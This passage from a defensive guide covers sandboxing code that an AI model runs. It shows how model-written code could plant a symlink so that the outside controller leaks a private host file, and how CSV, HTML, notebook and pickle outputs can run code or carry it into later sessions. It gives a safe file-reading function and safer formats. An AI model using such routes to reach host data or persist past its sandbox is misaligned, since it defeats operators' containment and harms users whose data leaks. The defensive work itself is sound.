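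The controller can itself be the trusted program outside. Suppose the code creates a symbolic link called `report.csv` that points to a private file on the host. The link leads nowhere inside the container, but a controller that opens it from outside would read the private file and give it to the user, who in this case may be the attacker. This function refuses links and anything else that isn't an ordinary file:

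```python
import os, stat

def read_output(path, limit=50_000_000):
    fd = os.open(path, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK)
    try:
        info = os.fstat(fd)
        if not stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode) or info.st_size > limit:
            raise ValueError("not an ordinary file, or too large")
        with os.fdopen(fd, "rb", closefd=False) as f:
            return f.read(limit)
    finally:
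        os.close(fd)
```

It checks only the last part of the path, so a link in place of a subfolder would still get through. The simplest fix is to accept files only from the top level of the output folder.

### Files that can run code when someone opens them

An ordinary file can also be harmful, depending on the program that opens it:

| File | Risk | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| PNG chart, plain text | low | keep the viewer up to date |
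| CSV table | a spreadsheet program may treat a cell as a formula | import the columns as text |
| HTML report | scripts run in the browser | use a sandboxed frame or an image |
| Saved notebook | stored output can contain scripts | clear the output first |
| Pickle file | loading it can run any code | use a data-only format |

A CSV file can be unsafe even when the model isn't hostile. If a stranger typed a formula into a web form, correct code will copy it from the input table to the output table. Saving the result as an Excel file may not help, because the Python libraries that pandas uses for this normally turn text beginning with an equals sign into a formula.

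A notebook file contains the code and also its saved output, which may include HTML and JavaScript. Jupyter has a defence against this. It keeps a signature for notebooks that the user has run or marked as trusted, and in any other notebook it removes unsafe HTML and doesn't run saved scripts. The defence depends on a secret key in the user's Jupyter folder, which is another reason to keep that folder away from the kernel. It also doesn't cover a notebook exported as a web page, because a browser runs the scripts in it like those on any other page. This command removes the saved output and leaves the code:

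```bash
jupyter nbconvert --clear-output report.ipynb
```

Clearing the output also removes the charts, so the user has to run the notebook again to see them. The rerun should happen in the sandbox, because any harmful code is still in the cells.

Pickle files, which store Python objects, need the most care, because loading one can run code and the user may load it days later without a sandbox. The request that produces one can sound harmless, such as "save the trained model so that I can use it tomorrow". scikit-learn models are usually saved with joblib, which is based on pickle and carries the same risk, whatever the file extension.

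The user can save tables as CSV or Parquet and neural network weights as safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels. For other models, the user can keep the training script, read it, and then retrain the model, or load the saved model only inside another sandbox.

A pickle file can also carry code from one session into the next, even if the controller starts a new container each time. If consecutive sessions handle different customers' data, the operator should delete pickle files between them.
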